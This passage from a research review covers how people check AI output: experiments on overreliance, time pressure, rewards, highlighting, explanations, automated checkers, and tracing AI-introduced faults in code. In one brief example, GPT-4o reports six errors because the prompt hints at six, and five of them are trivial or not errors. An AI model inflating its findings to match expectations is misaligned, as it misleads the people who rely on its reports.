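chance it is wrong × chance that checking fixes it × cost of leaving the error in > cost of checking

Say an analyst is reviewing a figure in an AI-drafted report. The analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that the figure is wrong, expects a check to fix 80% of mistakes, and would need five hours to deal with a mistake that got out. Checking then saves 5% × 80% × 300 = 12 minutes on average, so a five-minute check is worthwhile. Other reviewers would face different sums:

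| Reviewer | Chance of an error | Chance that checking fixes it | Expected saving | Cost of checking | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst | 5% | 80% | 12 minutes | 5 minutes | Yes |
| An expert in the subject | 5% | 95% | 14 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |
| Someone in a hurry, for whom each minute counts three times | 5% | 80% | 12 minutes | 15 minutes | No |
| Someone with a claim that is hard to verify | 5% | 40% | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | No |
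| Someone who has seen a long run of good output | 1% | 80% | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | No |

The account therefore predicts that experts will catch more errors, people in a hurry will catch fewer, and more errors will survive in output that is hard to verify. It also predicts that people who have come to trust an AI will check it less, even if they know the subject well. The reviewer estimates all of these quantities and may get them wrong.

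Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with mazes. Participants had to pick the real exit from four, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. People who saw only the suggestion accepted wrong ones more often on medium-sized mazes than on small ones, where tracing the route takes less effort. On the largest mazes, highlighting the AI's route reduced overreliance, since it makes a wrong path easier to spot. In an experiment with 114 people, participants accepted wrong suggestions less often when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

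Another possible explanation for the higher miss rate in larger mazes is that people try to check the AI's suggestion and fail, rather than deciding not to check. Someone who gets lost in a large maze still has to pick an exit, and the AI's suggestion is a much better guess than a random one.

### Checking figures from emissions reports

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied a task closer to office work. They showed 2,784 online workers tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves and modeled the wrong ones on the kinds of mistakes that language models make on this task. Each worker checked ten tables, and the researchers measured performance on the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

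| What the researchers varied | Effect on the last seven tables |
|---|---|
| Whether people who rejected a value had to enter the right one | With the requirement, people missed more errors but rejected fewer correct values |
| Whether the first three values were all right or all wrong | No meaningful effect |
| Whether the most accurate 10% of people would earn a £0.75 bonus | No meaningful effect |

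The requirement to enter the right value added effort to correcting the AI rather than to checking it, because it applied only after someone had decided that the AI was wrong. It still made people object less often. Overall accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared after adjustment. Beck and colleagues emphasise the extra missed errors, but the requirement seems to have made people more reluctant to object without making them worse at telling right values from wrong ones. In ordinary work, where most values are right, the drop in needless changes could outweigh the extra missed errors, unless a missed error does much more harm than a needless change.

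The bonus was a weak test of whether rewards matter, because a one-in-ten chance of 75 pence is worth about 7.5 pence, on top of the £1.95 everyone earned for the task.

Some errors were much harder to catch than others. People rejected 82% of values with a spelling mistake, such as a confused digit, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They rejected only 31% of values that broke the reporting rules, although every screen showed a summary of the rules. Each figure comes from very few tables, but the differences fit the prediction about output that is hard to verify.

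People spent an average of 55 seconds on the screens they got wrong, the same as on those they got right, so they do not seem to have missed the harder errors by skipping the work. In one case, only 21% of people accepted a correct value from the AI. Recognising that it was correct required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and more effort would not have helped much without that knowledge.

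### What people learn from seeing errors

People who see an AI make more mistakes should expect more mistakes from it and check its work more carefully. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they expect more mistakes, but not whether they check more carefully. 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The last column of the table shows the reward multiplied by the tool's success rate.

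| Failures that people saw | Average bid | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 30% | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 50% | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Participants bid less for tools that failed more often, but their bids fell by only 6 cents when the expected reward fell by 20. They had to write their own prompts, which may explain why they bid so little for the more reliable tool. But even if they expected 40% of their prompts to fail, their bids should have fallen by 12 cents, so they seem to have adjusted too little.

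Anthis and colleagues also varied whether the failures occurred on the simplest or the most complex diagrams. They expected failures on simple diagrams to deter people more, because such failures make a tool harder to predict. The average bids were $0.23 and $0.25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Bids measure how much people want to use a tool. The emissions experiment comes closer to measuring whether they catch its mistakes. Making the first three values wrong raised the share of wrong values across all ten tables from 40% to 70%, yet people missed about as many of the later errors. One possible explanation is that people who didn't notice the early errors had no reason to think less of the AI. The experiment did not test what happens when errors become rare.

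People with a low opinion of an AI do not necessarily check it well either. Participants in *To Err Is AI!* (2024) estimated that an AI had got about 58% of tasks right, when it had got 80% right. They rejected some of its advice and finished with 64% accuracy, so they would have done better to accept all of it. Skitka's students also underestimated their aid's accuracy, but still followed most of its wrong instructions.

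### Following wrong answers to reasoning problems

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

In the first of three experiments, 359 people each attempted seven such problems. A random 238 of them could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The researchers secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the problems right. People with access to it got 71.0% right when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong.

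Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the problems. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny. But the experiment didn't measure how much people thought about their answers. Some may have considered the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing, especially as it supported an answer that already seemed right.

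The 79.8% also overstates the number of errors that the chatbot added. For every 100 problems on which it was wrong, people consulted it on about 53 and followed it on about 42, which is the provenance count. But people with the chatbot made about 69 errors on these problems, compared with 54 for people without it, so the net excess is only about 14. Many of those who followed the chatbot would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway.

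On these figures, a chatbot would reduce people's accuracy overall only if it were wrong more than about 64% of the time. This assumes people would treat it the same way at any error rate.

People with the chatbot were more confident in their answers than people without it, averaging 77% compared with 65%. Their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot was set to give more wrong answers. If reviewers use their confidence to decide what to recheck, they are likely to leave such errors in.

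### Working against the clock

People in a hurry might follow wrong advice more often, shift their answers further towards it, or try to correct it and fail. Experiments on time pressure differ in which of these effects they measure.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, measured how often people followed wrong AI advice. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying rules to the aliens' symptoms. In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with on-screen timers that pressed them to answer quickly or without that pressure. Under time pressure, people followed wrong advice more often when the AI's recommendation appeared before they answered than when they received other kinds of help. Without time pressure, there was no such difference.

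Shaw and Nave got a different result in their second experiment, in which 485 people solved problems with or without a 30-second limit. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. The result may differ from that of the alien puzzles because Shaw and Nave's participants had to spend some of their 30 seconds asking the chatbot, whereas Swaroop's saw the recommendation automatically.

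The time limit did make it harder to correct the chatbot. In an analysis of all three of their experiments, Shaw and Nave looked at problems where people had consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Under time pressure, people rejected the chatbot's answer and found the right one on 6% of these problems, a drop of about 12 percentage points. They rejected its answer but still got the problem wrong on 14%, a rise of about 8 points. Some of those wrong answers may have been timeouts, which the researchers counted as wrong. A study that records only whether people followed the AI would not detect this effect.

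An experiment in computational pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), measured how far people moved towards wrong advice. Its measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist correctly estimates that 30% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, but the AI's estimate is 70%. Moving to 40% gives a weight of advice of 0.25, and moving to 60% gives 0.75. A count of how often people yield to wrong advice would include both equally, even though the second estimate is three times as far off.

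The average weight of advice was significantly higher under time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes this as more severe automation bias, where severity refers to how far people moved toward the AI's advice, not how often. Performance generally declined under time pressure, but the decline was less evident when people had the AI. An AI can therefore be most useful to people in a hurry and also sway them most when it is wrong.

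### Rewards for being right

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some of the 450 participants 20 cents for each correct answer, plus entry into a $20 lottery, and told them after each problem whether they had got it right. When this group consulted the chatbot, they rejected its wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious.

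Rewards and feedback also helped people on the one problem that each of them solved without the chatbot:

| Group | Correct without the chatbot | Correct when the chatbot was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 42.4% | 30.7% | 11.7 points |
| Rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | 18.7 points |

People with rewards made fewer errors when the chatbot was wrong, but the gap between their performance with wrong advice and their performance unaided did not shrink. It appeared to grow, but that could be due to chance. The rewards may therefore have made people better at the problems without reducing the harm from wrong advice. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of money from that of feedback, which showed people that the chatbot could be wrong.

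In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave people the option of not answering. Five experiments with 3,132 people used six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose questions that the AI in the experiments nearly always got wrong, so the results show what happens when an AI fails but don't measure how often AI fails.

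When nothing was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for people with AI. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. People with AI also rarely declined to answer. In one experiment, they declined 3% of the questions, compared with 44% for people without AI. The results were similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically rather than on request.

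In some groups, people earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In an experiment that reminded them of this before each question, people with AI consulted it less often than AI users with no money at stake, and they answered 16% of the questions correctly, compared with 11%. But they declined only 8% and got about 76% wrong, so they lost an average of 6 cents per question. They would have lost nothing by declining every question. People without AI who faced the same stakes roughly broke even.

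In finished work, declining to answer means leaving a gap or marking a fact as unknown. An AI that always answers can fill that visible gap with a wrong answer, a commission error that a later reader has to find.

### Knowing the subject and knowing the AI

Subject knowledge and experience with AI both affect whether people check AI output. Subject knowledge makes checking faster and more likely to succeed, while experience with AI changes how likely people think an error is. An expert who has seen a tool succeed hundreds of times may see little reason to check its output, even if they could easily find its mistakes.

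The evidence on subject knowledge mostly supports the prediction. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones, and programmers with security experience copied less of an assistant's database code. The low catch rate for emissions values that broke the reporting rules is also consistent with the prediction. But researchers can't randomly assign experience, so some of these results may reflect other differences between experts and novices, such as age, confidence or attitudes to technology.

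Experts may also resist AI errors because they have more confidence in their own judgment, not just because checking takes them less effort. This may be why the very experienced readers of brain scans resisted false marks without being more accurate on their own. Such resistance could become a problem with a very accurate AI, because it would also lead experts to reject good advice.

Experience with AI can lead people to expect more errors or fewer, depending on whether they find out when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave's participants received feedback after every problem and became more selective. At work, someone who misses an error may never hear about it and so remember the output as another success. Long experience could then make an AI seem more reliable than it is, but these experiments were too short to test this.

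Of the people who checked emissions figures, 1,230 had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation at least a week earlier. Those with more favourable views missed more errors. More sceptical people rejected more correct values but were more accurate overall. Their advantage may depend on how often the AI was wrong, which was in four of the seven values that counted. If only one value in 20 were wrong, the same scepticism could cause more errors than it prevented.

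In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people were more likely to follow AI's wrong answers if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they did better on a short intelligence test. The experiments did not assign these traits at random, so changing how much someone trusts AI might not change how well they check its answers.

### Where the cost-benefit account fails

On this account, checking is a choice that people adjust when costs and benefits change. Swaroop and colleagues found behaviour that looks more like a habit. In their first experiment, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, alternating between blocks with and without a timer. People changed their behaviour when they first encountered the timer, then kept behaving in much the same way after it was gone. If they had weighed the costs afresh, they should have gone back to checking more carefully. In both experiments, people who overrelied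 on the AI more in the first half of the session also tended to do so in the second.

Declining to answer the film questions takes no effort, so a wish to save effort cannot explain why people with AI stopped declining. They probably believed the AI's answers, since their confidence was high. The effort-saving account can accommodate this because it allows for mistaken beliefs about the chance of an error, but it does not explain why one unverified answer should change those beliefs so much.

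The account also does little to explain why some people check and still fail. Those who missed the emissions errors spent as long on the task as those who caught them, and Shaw and Nave's participants sometimes rejected a wrong answer but then gave another wrong one. A larger reward would do little to help someone who lacks the knowledge or time to find the right answer.

Mistaken beliefs and unmeasured effort also make the account hard to disprove. For example, a bonus that people ignore may have been too small, and people who fail to check after encountering errors may not have noticed them. A stricter test would ask people how likely they think an error is, measure how long a proper check takes them, and use both figures to predict which outputs they will check.

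Even where the account is right, reviewers can make sensible choices that leave harmful errors in place. Reviewers mainly weigh the consequences for themselves, but other people often bear most of the harm. If a false diagnosis would take a doctor an hour to correct and put a patient through months of unnecessary treatment, a check may be well worth doing even if it takes the doctor more time than it saves.

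## Experiments on interfaces that help people catch errors

If people skip checks because the effort seems to outweigh the benefit, a different interface might change that choice. Designers can make people think before they accept AI output, point them to likely errors, or make individual claims easier to verify. They can also have a second AI check the output, or plant errors to see whether reviewers are reading it.

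Any of these interfaces may lead people to reject more correct output as well as more wrong output, which matters because most output in ordinary work is correct. A full test would measure both effects and the time people take, but few experiments measure all three.

### Making people think before they accept

In medicine and aviation, people use checklists and similar steps to interrupt hasty judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice, click a button or wait 30 seconds before seeing them.

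| Chose the right ingredient to remove | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals where the AI was right (implied) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

The last row follows from the other two, since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. When it was wrong, the forcing steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people had lost by seeing its advice. But people with a forcing step also seem to have gained 5 points less from correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. That 5-point difference could be due to chance. If it is real, and people would behave the same way with a better AI, forcing steps would lower overall accuracy whenever the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time.

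The three forcing steps gave similar results. People rated systems with these steps as more complex than those that showed the advice immediately, but not as more mentally demanding. People who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions about an AI's plan, the list of steps it proposes before it writes. In their experiment, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. The researchers planted an error in three of the plans, such as a missing essential step, and carried it into the drafts.

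Some participants had to say what the AI had assumed in one of its steps. Others had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. Of the rest, some did both tasks and some did neither. Everyone then wrote feedback on the output.

People who answered only the assumptions question accepted faulty output least often, and people who answered only the what-if question accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who answered no question. The raw results are therefore better evidence for choosing the assumptions question over the what-if question than for asking any question at all.

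A statistical model that adjusted for individual differences seems to contradict even this, because it links the assumptions question to less accurate feedback. But the model also reverses the order of all four groups and implies that people did better on faulty plans than on sound ones. Both results contradict the raw figures, possibly because the model actually predicts inaccurate feedback. If so, its results favor the assumptions question, even over asking no question.

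The assumptions question does not seem to have made people reject sound output more often, and overall mental effort was similar in all four groups. Ghosh and colleagues write in their abstract that people found the what-if question more helpful, but the ratings of the two questions did not differ significantly. In separate interviews, six of 12 people preferred the assumptions question and four preferred the what-if question.

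A simpler kind of friction makes the AI's answer harder to reach. Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, had 100 people answer multiple-choice questions with optional AI help. In one group, people had to confirm that they wanted to see the AI's answer if a short quiz suggested they knew the subject better than the AI. This group looked at fewer AI answers, but its accuracy did not change significantly. It also looked at fewer answers in biology, where nobody had to confirm anything. An extra click can discourage people from looking at correct answers as well as wrong ones, and the effect may spread to subjects where they need the help.

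### Highlighting likely errors

Forcing steps slow people down everywhere, whereas highlights direct their effort to particular passages. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes an experiment at the consultancy Accenture, which involved 140 research professionals according to Fortune (2024). Participants had 70 hours to write two summaries of company profiles, using as much of ChatGPT's draft as they liked.

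Some people saw the draft without highlights. Others saw possible errors highlighted in orange and, below the draft, a blue list of facts from the prompt that the draft had left out. A "full friction" group also saw purple highlights on text that matched the prompt and trusted sources.

| Highlighting | Omissions caught | Time compared with no highlights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | – |
| Errors and omissions | 54% | No significant difference |
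| Errors, omissions and matching text | 48% | 43% longer on one summary, 61% longer on the other |

People without highlights also missed more errors than people with them, by 31% on the first summary and 10% on the second. The purple highlights added a lot of time with no apparent benefit, so marking only the problems worked best. The blue list probably helped because it turned omissions into text people could read. Even so, people with the list left about half of the omissions unfixed, though they may have decided that some of the facts were not worth adding.

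The highlights may have been better than a real product's, because people helped prepare them. The article also does not report how often participants removed correct statements.

People who saw highlights were no more likely than the others to say they had become more aware of what errors to look for. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Gosline, one of the researchers, suggests that people overestimate their ability to detect errors. But people may in fact learn little about finding errors when a tool does it for them.

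Highlights help people catch errors only if they mark the parts likely to need fixing. A language model writes code in small pieces called tokens and assigns each one a probability. A tool could highlight the least probable tokens, but a low probability often means only that there were several good options, such as different names for a variable. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared this method with highlighting the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit. They identified those tokens by having nine programmers fix the same code in advance, so the highlights came close to showing exactly where the code needed fixing.

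Thirty other programmers then completed three tasks with a flawed draft from OpenAI's Codex. They had up to ten minutes for each task.

| Highlighting | Average time | Tests that the code passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 minutes | 38% |
| Least probable tokens | 9.6 minutes | 30% |
| Tokens likely to need editing | 8.6 minutes | 50% |

Programmers were significantly faster when likely edits were highlighted than when improbable tokens were, but the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Highlighting improbable tokens had no clear benefit over no highlights.

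### How unmarked text can look safe

A highlighter also affects how people treat the text it leaves unmarked. Suppose a draft contains 1,000 statements, of which 100 are false, and a tool marks 60 of the false statements and 40 true ones. Of the 900 unmarked statements, 40 (4.4%) are false, compared with 10% in the whole draft. By the cost-benefit account, a reviewer therefore has good reason to check the unmarked text less, which makes those 40 errors harder to catch than they would have been without the tool.

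In a hypothetical example, reviewers catch 40% of errors without highlights. With highlights, they catch 80% of the marked errors but only 20% of the unmarked ones.

| | No highlights | Tool marks 60 of 100 errors | Tool marks 30 of 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked errors caught | – | 48 of 60 | 24 of 30 |
| Unmarked errors caught | 40 of 100 | 8 of 40 | 14 of 70 |
| Errors left in the draft | 60 | 44 | 62 |

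The better tool helps overall, but reviewers using it miss 32 of the 40 errors it leaves unmarked, whereas reviewers without highlights would have missed 24 of them. The weaker tool does more harm than good. With these catch rates, a highlighter has to mark more than a third of the errors to help at all, and even more if the errors it misses are the most serious ones.

The assumption that reviewers catch half as many unmarked errors is plausible. The mammography readers studied by Taib and colleagues caught just over half as many of the cancers missed by the AI when they worked with it as without it, though the order of the readings may explain part of the drop.

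An AI's questions may have a similar effect to highlights. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people reviewed AI responses with planted faults, in some cases after the AI had asked clarifying questions. When it had asked questions, people reported 23% of the faults related to what it had asked about and 37% of the others. They may have assumed the AI would get right whatever it had asked about. People who had not answered any questions reported 38% of the faults, compared with 30% overall for those who had, but that difference could be due to chance.

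The programming experiment gives little sign that highlighting likely edits made programmers neglect the rest of the code. They kept 87% of unmarked tokens when likely edits were highlighted and 79% of all tokens when nothing was, but the second figure includes the tokens that most needed editing. The published rates imply that, without highlights, programmers also kept about 87% of the other tokens.

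One task, converting numbers to base 7, shows how an error can remain after a programmer fixes what was highlighted. The only highlight was on an unwanted "0". Deleting it made the code pass every test the programmers could run, but the code still failed on one unusual input. Three of the nine programmers with this highlight submitted code with that flaw, as did two of the 11 without highlights. These numbers are too small to tell whether the highlight mattered.

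### Making claims easier to check

An explanation or a source can make an AI's answer easier to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested explanations and sources with 308 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no factual questions. The AI answered half of the questions correctly. Each of its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

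| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Time when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 0.9 minutes |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 1.1 minutes |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 1.4 minutes |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 1.4 minutes |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources on their own made people agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones, but people took about half a minute longer when the answer was wrong. People agreed with wrong answers at high rates partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot.

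People opened a source only about a quarter of the time. Opening more would have been informative, because the sources were real and mostly accurate even when the AI's answer was wrong. Links would not protect people in the same way if the AI invented its sources or cited pages that repeated its mistake.

Some explanations also contained contradictions that exposed their errors. In one, the AI wrongly stated that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. The researchers had found earlier that people take such contradictions as a sign that an answer is unreliable. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one, so people cannot rely on contradictions to catch wrong answers.

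Another way to make an AI's answer easier to check is to highlight the facts in the question that support it. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked answers to arithmetic and reading problems. The highlights helped them work faster but also tended to make answers look correct.

The form of an explanation may also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 radiologists 20 written cases with images. Some worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

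| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with working alone | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for its first choice | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation, so the reasoning did not clearly help them reject errors, although Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps physicians identify them. Step-by-step reasoning looks better than the list of five diagnoses, which may have discouraged radiologists from considering others.

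GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, which gave those radiologists better advice to follow. Their advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. It was not significant in the cases where the format did not change whether GPT-4 was right, but the format could also make less difference in those cases. The error figures are also fragile because GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven cases in each format.

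### Adding an automated checker

A second AI can do some of the checking. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran AI reviewers on them. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Litvak ran them between March and June 2026, so newer models may do better.

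All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that it had reported all its measures and exclusions. Its absence might lead a careful reviewer to ask whether the researchers had left out inconvenient results, but none of the systems flagged it. People also struggle to notice what a text leaves out, so an AI checker may share this weakness with the person it is supposed to help.

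Using several checkers costs little in fees. GPT-5.5 cost about $0.30 per paper, though Refine.ink, a commercial tool, cost about $50. The larger burden is the time it takes to read the results. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper. An author who spent two minutes on each comment would need about an hour and 40 minutes per paper. The 11 systems that Litvak lists made 3,641 comments, including duplicates.

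Many of those comments may be right, because the original papers had flaws too, but Litvak did not measure false alarms. *To Err Is Human* (2025) shows how to measure both false alarms and missed errors. People judged whether 316 problems that a checker had flagged in published AI papers were real, and the researchers planted 90 errors in other copies of papers to see how many the checker would find.

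A checker's performance also depends on its instructions. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models found 12.1% of 145 known errors when they reviewed papers normally and 22.2% when the prompt told them to verify the content. But instructions can produce false alarms. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-4o reported one error in a passage when it was given no hint. When the prompt suggested that there were six, it reported exactly six, and the five new ones were trivial or not errors.

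Expectations can also affect how much an AI checks. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer looked up figures to check drafts with an error rate of 30%. When the researchers told it the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. It caught every planted error in the figures it looked up, so fewer lookups could let more errors survive.

These tests show how many errors a checker can report. None of them included a person who had to act on the checker's comments, so they don't show how many errors an author would fix or how much correct text an author would spoil.

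### Testing reviewers with deliberate errors

Planted errors can also be part of everyday work. Axon, which makes police body cameras, sells Draft One, a tool that turns the cameras' audio into a draft report for the officer to edit. *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024) describes an optional setting that inserts silly sentences, such as one about a flying squirrel, to check that officers read the draft. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide*, each agency's administrators choose the safeguard settings. Axon's chief executive said most agencies would not use the silly sentences.

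This test can catch an officer who does not read the draft. It does not show whether an officer who reads it would notice a plausible mistake, such as a threat attributed to the wrong person, because an officer can tell that a flying squirrel does not belong without checking the recording. The test also needs a safeguard, since a planted sentence that an officer misses could end up in a sworn report.

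Such tests would be more useful if agencies could compare drafts with finished reports. The digital-rights group EFF found that Draft One did not keep its original drafts, so supervisors could not see which errors officers had corrected. Neither Stanley nor EFF gives figures on how often officers miss the silly sentences, how long the test takes, or whether it makes officers more careful with the rest of the report.

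*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a more demanding test for workers who use an automated checker. They review cases with and without the checker, some of which contain planted errors, and the organisation counts false alarms as well as misses. It can then calculate d′, the measure of how well people tell wrong items from right ones. If the people and the checker contribute independent evidence, and the checker gives a graded score for each case, their results should combine like this:

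(d′ of people with the checker)² = (d′ of people alone)² + (d′ of the checker alone)²

For example, people alone might catch 50% of errors while wrongly flagging 5% of correct items, a d′ of about 1.6. A checker with a d′ of 2.5 would catch about 80% at the same false-alarm rate. Together, the people and the checker should reach a d′ of about 3.0 and catch 91%. If they catch noticeably fewer, people may be deferring to the checker, or both may be missing the same errors.

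Such a test needs many cases. Even with 100 wrong items and 100 correct ones, the estimate of 1.6 would have a margin of error of about 0.5, so the test could easily miss a gradual decline in skill. The test also measures only how well people detect the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

### Finished work and stated judgements

Only the two highlighting experiments measured errors in something people had written or edited. The others scored a decision, a comment or the output of a checker.

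| Intervention | Study | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing steps | Buçinca and colleagues | Choice of ingredients |
| Questions about a plan | Ghosh and colleagues | Written feedback on a draft |
| An extra click | Collins and colleagues | Multiple-choice answers |
| Highlighted errors and omissions | MIT Sloan Management Review | Submitted summaries |
| Highlighted code | Vasconcelos and colleagues | Finished code |
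| Clarifying questions | *Is That Clear?* | Faults named in requests for changes |
| Explanations and sources | *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | Yes-or-no answers |
| Explanation formats | Spitzer and colleagues | Diagnoses of written cases |
| Automated checkers | Litvak | The checkers' comments |

In some jobs, a diagnosis or an answer is close to the final product, but feedback on a draft is further from it. People who report a fault may still fix it badly. They may also fix a fault without reporting it, or notice one and say nothing, as some of Atlassian's reviewers may have done when a proposal looked polished. An intervention that increases the number of faults people report could therefore affect the finished document more or less than it affects the reports.

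These experiments were also short, most lasting a single session. People who are asked the same question before every draft may learn to answer it without thinking, and people who use a good highlighting tool for months may stop reading unmarked text. To test this, researchers would need to follow the same reviewers for months and occasionally plant errors that the tool does not mark.

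## Tracing AI errors in deployed software

Most of the experiments lasted a single session, but public software projects keep a record of every change for years. Programmers usually store their code in Git, which saves each set of changes as a *commit* with the date, the author's name and a short message. Researchers can use these records to find out when a fault entered the code, whether an AI tool wrote it and how long it stayed.

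### How to trace a fault

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, start from commits made by AI tools and follow the faults forward in time. Their method has four steps:

1. Find commits that carry an AI tool's signature. This can be the tool's account name or email address, or a line in the commit message that lists the tool as a co-author.
2. Run static analysis on each changed file as it was before the commit and as it was afterwards. Static analysis is software that searches code for known faulty or risky patterns without running it.
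3. Compare the two sets of warnings. A warning counts against the commit if it appears only afterwards and points to a line that the commit changed. Old warnings can shift to new line numbers when someone adds code above them, so the researchers match those up first.
4. Run the same analysis on the project's latest version and look for the same warning next to similar code.

In a project called hysteria2, for example, GitHub Copilot wrote a commit containing code that stopped a system service by passing a line of text to the command shell. An attacker who can influence such text can add their own commands, which is known as command injection. Here the text was constant, so an attacker could not have exploited it, but the code would have become vulnerable if a programmer had later inserted a user's input into the text. A later commit removed the risky setting, with the message "Improve code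 security by removing shell=True from subprocess calls". The flaw was a propagated error from when the project accepted it until that later commit.

The source of this flaw is clearly documented, but who fixed it is less clear. Liu and colleagues credit a human developer in their main text but describe the fix as Copilot-assisted in a caption.

Other researchers work backwards from a fault that someone has already fixed. They look at which lines the fix changed, then use the command `git blame` to find the commit that last touched those lines. If that commit has an AI signature, they attribute the fault to AI. This can go wrong when a later commit only reformatted the faulty line, because `git blame` then returns that commit instead of the one that introduced the fault.

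### How many faults stay in the code

Liu and colleagues applied their method to 302,579 AI-authored commits from five coding assistants. The commits came from 6,299 public projects, each of which at least 100 GitHub users had starred. The researchers found 484,366 issues:

| Type of issue | Issues introduced | Share of all issues | Share of AI commits affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | 8.5% |
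| Correctness issues | 28,931 | 6.0% | 0.5% |
| Security issues | 22,687 | 4.7% | 1.7% |

Code smells are patterns that make code harder to maintain, such as an unused variable. Many are untidy rather than wrong, so the total of nearly half a million is a poor measure of how often AI code fails. All the issues came from about 9% of the commits, which introduced 17.5 each on average.

More than 80% of the correctness issues were undefined names. In Intel's librealsense project, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined it, which caused an error when the program ran. A maintainer added the definition three weeks later.

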